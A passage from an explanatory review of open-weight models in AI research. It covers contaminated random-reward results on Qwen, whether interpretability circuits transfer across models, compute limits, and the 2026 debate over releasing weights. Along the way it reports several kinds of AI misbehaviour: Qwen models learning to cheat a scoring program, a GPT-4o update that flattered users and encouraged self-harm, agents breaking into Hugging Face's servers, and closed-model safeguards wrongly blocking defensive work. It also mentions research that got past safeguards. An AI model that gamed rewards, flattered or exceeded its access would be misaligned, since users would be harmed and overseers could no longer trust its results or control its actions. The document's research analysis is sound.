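With either set of solutions, training rewarded the same mistakes in both checkpoints, yet the later one gained more. The number of rewarded mistakes can't explain that difference, so something about the checkpoint itself must affect how it responds to training. The averages are a fairer guide than the best runs, because a researcher needs the answer key to know which run was best.

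Mao and colleagues also doubt that clipping is the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints on worked solutions with the numbers masked, which involves no scores, the later checkpoints again benefited most. When they replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a mid-training checkpoint still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. It hardly changed without the instruction. They suggest that the model already has much of the ability it needs, and that training can bring it out with just an instruction to do mathematics.

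The arithmetic problems were new, so OLMo can't have memorised them. But it may have been trained on very similar ones, since its gains from random scores appeared just after the developers added task-focused material. Researchers can search OLMo's published training data for such problems, which nobody outside Alibaba can do for Qwen2.5-Math.

### The cost of relying on a convenient model

Qwen became the usual choice for this research because it was free to download and good at mathematics. It also improved easily, so new training methods tended to look successful on it. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, sometimes alongside others. That is far above Qwen's share of research papers overall. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination threatens every result obtained with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024.

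Their survey includes other findings that differed between models. In one study, researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct scores. A team that used only Qwen might have concluded that scoring programs needn't be very accurate. But in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's performance collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of the scores.

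Faults can also be specific to one model family. In another study, researchers trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the scoring program, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Two models, both from the Qwen family, soon began to cheat regularly. The other four, including Llama 3.1 8B, cheated little or not at all. The researchers could have mistaken the cheating for a general danger if they had tested only Qwen, or missed it if they had tested only Llama.

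Open weights helped researchers discover the problem quickly. Wu's team published its evidence of contamination about a month after Shao's paper, and within sixteen months other groups had tested explanations on Qwen, Llama and OLMo. If Qwen2.5-Math had been closed, researchers could have done little more than prompt it to complete test questions.

But the discovery came quickly only because someone tried a second model family, which many earlier studies hadn't done. The cause is still unsettled. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, suspects that Qwen was trained on the test's questions with the numbers changed. He writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that such behaviour makes the models "messier to do science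 on", and that nobody can be sure of the cause without the training data.

Shao's team and the survey both recommend testing several model families and including random scores as a control. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using test questions newer than the model. It isn't clear how many researchers have followed this advice, since the survey mixes studies from before and after the warning. These precautions are still needed with a newer Qwen model, because Yan's team gave partial questions to Qwen3-8B and found the same signs of contamination as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

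## Tests of whether a mechanism holds in other models

Like the gains from random scores, an explanation of how a model works may hold in one model family and fail in another. Studying a model's internal mechanisms is slow, and researchers often do it on one small open model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how widely the resulting explanations apply to other models.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

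A circuit is the set of parts in a model that together carry out one task. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which then process each token separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described one of the best-known circuits, found in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name, here "Mary", a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

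The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons, because later parts may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. The average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated.

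The model's score was the difference in log probability between the right name and the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". With only the circuit working normally, the score was about 3.10, which makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable. The circuit's faithfulness, meaning the share of the full model's score that it kept, was therefore 87%.

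When the researchers disabled the circuit's name-copying heads, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but it was still incomplete. A search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 points.

The explanation led to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of "John". The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

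They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small number of heads again acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the names, so the larger model seemed to need a more complicated explanation.

### What "the same mechanism" can mean

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five properties that two models' mechanisms might share. Each supports a different claim and needs different evidence.

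| Property | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that copy a name | Interventions on the heads in both models |
| Position | The heads sit about halfway through the layers | The location of the heads in both models |
| Development | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens of training | Checkpoints from both training runs |
| Relation | The heads depend on other heads that attend to the previous token | Tests of the connections between the heads |
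| Configuration | The heads' weights occupy a similar region | Both sets of weights and a valid way to compare them |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum requirement for calling two mechanisms the same, however similar their positions. If they also match on the other properties, the case for a shared mechanism is more convincing.

He tried out the framework on heads that attend to the previous token. For each head, he averaged the share of attention that each token gave to the one before it:

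R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. He calculated R at 16 checkpoints in nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In all four sizes, heads with a high R appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised.

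The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the random seed differed. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, in which all the models had the same training data and similar designs. He measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them, so his experiment doesn't test the functional claim.

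### Several circuits for one task

Comparing the mechanism for a task in two models assumes that each model has only one mechanism for that task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption within GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, the name task could involve two or three people and use names or single letters.

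For each variant, the researchers used an automatic method to find a circuit made up of the 5% of connections that mattered most. They then tested whether that circuit was also faithful on related variants in the same model.

| Task | Each circuit worked on the other variant | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 pairs | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
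| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits worked in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs of variants. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about that object but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one variant may use everything the other uses and more.

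Rai and colleagues also measured how many connections the circuits shared, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The median was about 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 when one circuit did, and 0.54 when both did. For two circuits of 100 connections each, these medians correspond to about 62, 71 and 70 shared connections. Overlap therefore barely distinguishes pairs in which one circuit works on the other's variant from pairs in which both do.

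Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a stronger reason to distrust overlap between circuits. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence and changed only how common the words were. The 75 circuits they found looked different for rare and common words, but connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on new words of similar frequency also produced different circuits. The search method seems to pick one of many sets of connections that can do the same job.

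A test may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. To check whether their own tests were too weak, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network, then ran their tests, which detected the difference.

The two studies don't conflict. Makou's copying task closely resembles Rai's repeated sequences, on which every pair of circuits worked in both directions. The other three tasks varied in ways that could plausibly require a different computation.

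High faithfulness can also be misleading. When Rai's team mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the method found a single circuit in Llama with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than no circuit at all. The mixed circuit had combined parts of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

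Comparing circuits from different models is harder, because a connection in GPT-2 has no exact counterpart in Llama, so researchers can't simply run one model's circuit in another. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, were 52% to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Given Makou's results, these percentages can't establish whether the models calculate in the same way.

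### Attention sinks without GPT-2's mechanism

Attention sinks, the tokens that receive attention a model doesn't need elsewhere, occur in nearly every model family researchers have examined. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traces how the smallest GPT-2 model produces them and compares that mechanism with the designs of other models.

GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token to encode its position. The feed-forward block in the first layer turns the first position's list into one with three extremely large numbers. The key weights in later layers use these numbers to compute the first position's key. Each head's query contains a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the token. This bias matches the first position's key unusually well, so every later token gives the first one a high attention score.

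The researchers disabled the parts one at a time on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the constant from the queries | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's encoding | 1.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 28.3% |
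| Disable the key weights that read the three large numbers | 36.7% |
| Disable the same number of key weights at random | 56.3% |
| Blank out the first token but keep its position | 56.1% |

The last two rows are controls, which make it unlikely that just any damage to the model would have weakened the sink, or that the identity of the first token was responsible.

These parts matter in GPT-2, but transformers can form sinks without them. Many models have no constant in their queries and still have strong sinks. Earlier studies also found sinks in transformers without position encodings and in others without feed-forward blocks. The GPT-2 researchers did not retrain their model without each part, so their argument relies on comparisons with other people's models. They also didn't investigate what replaces the missing parts in those models. Something else might do the job of the query constant,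 for example, in which case the mechanisms would have different parts but work in a broadly similar way.

How a model produces sinks affects which remedies work. Disabling the query constant can't weaken sinks in a model that has no such constant, but keeping the first four tokens in memory worked in Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia because it relies only on the sink being there.

### Agreement about what, but not where or how

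Wilam (2026) argues in *What, Where, and How* that whether models share mechanisms is several questions. The study compares two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust.

For each construct, Wilam looked for neurons (the individual units in the feed-forward blocks) that were active in every example in a varied set. He then excluded those that were also active when the keyword appeared in a comment or quoted text. If 1,000 neurons respond to a real "for" loop and 900 of them also respond to the word "for" in a comment, 10% are specific to the loop.

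Ranking constructs by their share of specific neurons gave largely similar results in Qwen and DeepSeek. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The share peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For six Python constructs, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons jumped in Qwen's second and third layers but stayed near zero in DeepSeek until about layer 10.

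The best layer for a probe differs between Qwen and DeepSeek, so a researcher who chose a layer by testing Qwen would probe the wrong layer in DeepSeek.

The agreement is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Both models processed the same examples, and Wilam notes that a construct's share depends heavily on how ambiguous its keyword is, a property of the programming language. He tested whether the neurons affect the output only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven constructs with reported results, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and "break" failed. With only two models, the study can't separate the effects of design, training data and chance.

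### Parts that recur

Induction heads are the best-supported example of a mechanism that many models share. If "Mary Smith" appears early in a text and "Mary" appears again later, an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes it more likely as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks "Smith" as the word that followed "Mary".

Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. Trott says these heads match across models on four of his five properties: they do the same job, form at similar points in training, tend to sit at similar relative depths and work with the same kind of partner head. He suggests that they are common because looking for earlier repetitions is an obvious way to predict the next token, which every language model learns to do. A head that chooses between Mary and John is useful for far fewer predictions.

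More complicated circuits can also recur within a model family. Tigges and colleagues, cited by Makou and colleagues, followed the name-choosing circuit through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The overall procedure stayed the same, but the individual attention heads that carried it out changed.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Features found with sparse autoencoders matched much better, even between models with different designs. A single neuron can respond to several concepts, which may make its counterparts in other models harder to find. But similar features don't guarantee similar computations. The same review describes two models that learned modular addition from different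 starting weights and developed qualitatively different circuits.

### From a small open model to a larger closed one

There is least reason to expect claims about a mechanism's location to hold in a closed model. The layer of a previous-token head can vary between training runs of the same small Pythia model, so researchers can't infer a circuit's layer in Claude from its layer in Llama. Anthropic's staff would have to locate the circuit again in Claude.

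A claim about function can be reasonable without direct inspection if the mechanism appears in many unrelated models and follows from what all of them are trained to do. Induction heads are an example, and a closed model that is a transformer trained to predict text very probably has heads that serve the same function. Such a claim is also reasonable when researchers have traced a behaviour to a specific part of the design and know that the closed model shares it. Gu and colleagues' retraining experiments linked attention sinks to the division in softmax, so an outsider who knew that a closed model used ordinary softmax could expect sinks. The outsider could not assume that the sinks arise as they do in GPT-2, and the prediction would change if the softmax had an extra term like the one in gpt-oss.

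Finding a circuit for one task in one model supports only a hypothesis about other models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in three models with about a billion weights each. The paper argues that if such differences persist in the largest models, circuits found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4. It did not test models of that size, so this remains a hypothesis.

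Outsiders can indirectly test whether an explanation of GPT-2's behavior also applies to a closed model by checking whether that model makes the mistakes the explanation predicts. For example, they could give a commercial chatbot the sentences in which both Mary and John are repeated. If the extra mention of Mary made no difference, the explanation would probably be wrong or incomplete for that model. If the chatbot made the same mistakes as GPT-2, the explanation would become more plausible, but a different mechanism could also cause them.

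To confirm that a mechanism found in an open model also operates in a closed one, someone has to intervene inside the closed model. OpenAI did this for emergent misalignment when it found a direction in GPT-4o's activations with effects similar to those of a direction outside researchers had found in Qwen. For most circuits described in open models, no company has published a comparable test.

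## Limits of scale and the dispute over releasing weights

Researchers who want to intervene inside a model need one they can download and run. The best downloadable models are somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, and the largest downloadable ones don't fit on most university groups' computers. In 2026, technology companies argued publicly about the dangers of releasing weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

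Epoch AI rates models on a single index of capability and estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margin of error for a single model is several points, so the average is more reliable than any one comparison.

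Other estimates range from about four to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking tasks. Mozilla based its estimate on measurements of how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate figures for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

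| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

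The gap in hacking has narrowed since AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should, which would exaggerate the gap.

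The best open model is about as capable as the commercial products of half a year earlier. That lag matters little for most research, but few groups can run the model.

### The memory a large model needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common processor in data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 18 of them, and a typical server holds eight. Newer processors have more memory, but they are also expensive.

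Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common set-up, training all the weights takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the error calculations and a record of recent changes.

| Model | Weights | To run at 4 bits | To run at 16 bits | To train all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model in Miller's sample | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 14 GB | 112 GB |
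| A large model in Miller's sample | 70 billion | 35 GB | 140 GB | 1.1 TB |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 1.5 TB | 12 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB | 45 TB |

These figures leave out the memory needed for the text the model is processing. Low-rank adaptation needs much less memory than full training, but the original weights still have to fit in memory. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token (one version of Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion), which saves computation but not memory, since any of the weights may be needed for the next token.

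Most of the models in Miller's sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and models of that size trail the commercial ones by more than four months. On one widely used index, Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single server ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor 23 points below. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics processor match the leading models within a year.

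*NIBench* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. It tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks, using the same software for all. Each of the 11 closed models scored higher than all eight open models, which the researchers ran locally. With step-by-step instructions, the best open model scored 0.845 out of 1 and the best closed one 0.994. Without instructions, the best scores were 0.658 and 0.949, so the gap nearly doubled. The two highest-scoring open models have 122 billion and 27 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3.

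A researcher can also rent access to a large open model from a company that hosts it. If the service returns only text, though, she can't read activations or change anything inside the model. Shared research facilities give more access. The US National Science Foundation funds one, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which hosts open models on its own hardware. Researchers send it a program that reads or alters activations, and it returns the results. They don't need their own processors, but they can study only the models the facility hosts.

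Model size affects what researchers find, apart from any doubt about whether an explanation of a small model applies to a large one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment, only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned in both runs. A group limited to models with 70 billion weights or fewer would probably have concluded that GPT-4o's behaviour didn't recur in open models.

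### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 set off the dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). K3 performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing American research through distillation.

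The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, had signed it by 3 August. Most of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their technology. The argument from research comes near the end, where the signatories write that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open weights let many people examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this to open-source software, which many programmers inspect and repair. They also ask the government to give researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

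The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that a ban is the wrong response because people defending against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, make a more cautious case for the research benefits, citing DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable of its time. But most of their paper is about risks, and they compare two OpenAI models to show why risks are harder to manage when the weights are public. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not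 do this with gpt-oss, whose larger version was getting more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but people could go on using and sharing the old one.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post on its website. He wrote that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse because it is hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". CAISI makes a similar point about safeguards in its full assessment of GLM-5.2, saying that people who run a model on their own hardware can get around its restrictions, however well it resists hostile prompts.

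Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and listed researchers among those who benefit. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release, and restrictions on chip sales to China and on large-scale distillation.

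His disagreement with the letter was therefore narrower than much of the coverage suggested. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he wrote, an attack might need little time and common materials, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years.

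Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. By September, according to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Whether the research justifies the risk

The work on activation probes gives the signatories some support on safeguards, because parts of the probe design Google selected for its experiments on Gemini came from research on open models. But Google runs every copy of Gemini itself, whereas someone who downloads an open model can leave the probe out.

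The evidence on attack and defence is also mixed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open models instead, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. A developer of closed models could give trusted defenders a less restricted version, but the defenders would depend on its approval. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer could watch for such use and close the account.

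Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. That may be true of many faults, because more people can find and repair them in an open system. But a repair reaches only the people who install it, so it doesn't resolve the objection that released weights can't be withdrawn.

Research provides a much stronger reason to have some capable open models than to release every new one. Most experiments on attention sinks, probes, circuits and random scores used models with 70 billion weights or fewer, and those models are already public. If developers had stopped releasing weights in July 2026, researchers could have kept using every model they had downloaded, but they could not have checked their findings on newer ones. Each year, outsiders would have had less reason to trust those findings.

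The research case for releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities has to rest on what researchers can learn only from that model. Few academic groups can run a model as big as Kimi K3, which also limits the research benefit. Hardware limits criminals too, but a well-funded criminal group could rent what it needs.

Developers could also try to make open models less dangerous, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite work in which such filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats and took less than 1% of the computation used for training. It also removed many harmless documents, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. Another team's filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that defences built into a model can, at best, make harmful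 changes take more work.

### How developers test open models before release

Amodei and the signatories agree that testing is useful. Testing a closed model in the form users will get may be enough, but a developer that publishes the weights also has to estimate what the model could do after other people alter it.

Few developers seem to do this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, proposed four evaluation practices for open models. It checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one followed all four, while most followed none. The reviewers applied their own standard, so some developers may have done other useful tests. A missing test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it leaves both sides in the dispute without the evidence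 they need.

OpenAI reported that, before releasing gpt-oss, it had retrained the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported doing this. OpenAI also had outsiders check its method, including METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models. METR reviewed the experiments on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks, but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

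The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for AI models, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out open ones. If so, the review omits the models that developers can't take back once released. There is also no common standard for release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

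### Staged release and deeper access to closed models

Several proposals would give researchers more access than a chat window provides without immediately publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when they can show that its risks are manageable. Many experts favour a staged release, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as its safety becomes clearer, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

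Early on, a developer might let a small group test the model or let customers fine-tune it through an interface. Casper and colleagues also discuss splitting a model, with users running some layers on their own machines and the developer keeping the rest. A researcher could train probes on the layers she had, but she couldn't trace a circuit through the whole network. Splitting also slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers.

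If a staged release ends with the weights becoming public, researchers lose only time. The nine-month delay to the full GPT-2 didn't prevent it from becoming one of the most studied models. If tests reveal a serious danger, the developer can stop at an earlier stage, and researchers can then use the model only through its interface. The main weakness of staged release is that a rival may publish something similar while a developer waits six months.

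A company could also keep its weights private but let approved researchers work on a fixed version of the model, reading the probability of any token and reading or changing activations. Outsiders could then test directly whether an explanation found in an open model holds in a closed one. The next table shows which studies of open models would have been possible with this deep access, and which with a staged release that has reached a fine-tuning interface.

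| Study | Fine-tuning interface | Deep access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Betley's discovery of emergent misalignment | Yes | Only if it includes fine-tuning |
| Soligo's direction that controls misalignment | No | Only if it includes fine-tuning |
| Xiao's test of dropping the first tokens | No | Only if researchers control the stored keys and values |
| McKenzie's comparison of probes | No | Yes |
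| The name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small | No | Yes |
| Cooper's probabilities for passages from books | No | Yes |
| Shao's training with random scores | Partly, if it accepts the researcher's own scores | Only if it includes such training |
| Mao's comparison of OLMo checkpoints | No | Only with checkpoints and further training |

Gu's experiments on the cause of attention sinks don't appear in the table because the decisive ones used small models that the team trained itself, so no company had to release anything. Gu's measurements of sinks in Llama and Mistral did require released weights.

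Deep access looks nearly as good as open weights for studying one model. It is much less useful for studying how widely a behaviour recurs across models, because each model's developer would have to agree. Schreiber and Goldstein compared 12 open models without asking anyone's permission, and Shao's team could try Llama and OLMo as soon as they got a strange result with Qwen. A company could also choose researchers it expected to be friendly, or withdraw the version they had used, which would prevent outsiders from repeating the work. Missing training data would remain a problem, as it is with most open-weight models.

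Some developers already compromise in another way, by publishing a small model and keeping a larger related model closed, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. Every study in the table except the one on OLMo checkpoints could be done in some form with a model like Gemma. But a researcher who finds a fault in Gemma can't look for its cause in Gemini.

Legal protection for outside testers would require less of companies than any of these arrangements. A company would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its products in good faith, even if the tests break its terms of use. This would help with work such as Ahmed's extraction of books from commercial products, which required getting past safeguards, and Chen's measurements of how GPT-4 changed. Researchers could also check more safely whether a fault found in an open model occurs in a closed one. But they would still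 see only text, so they couldn't rule out that a product had memorised a book.
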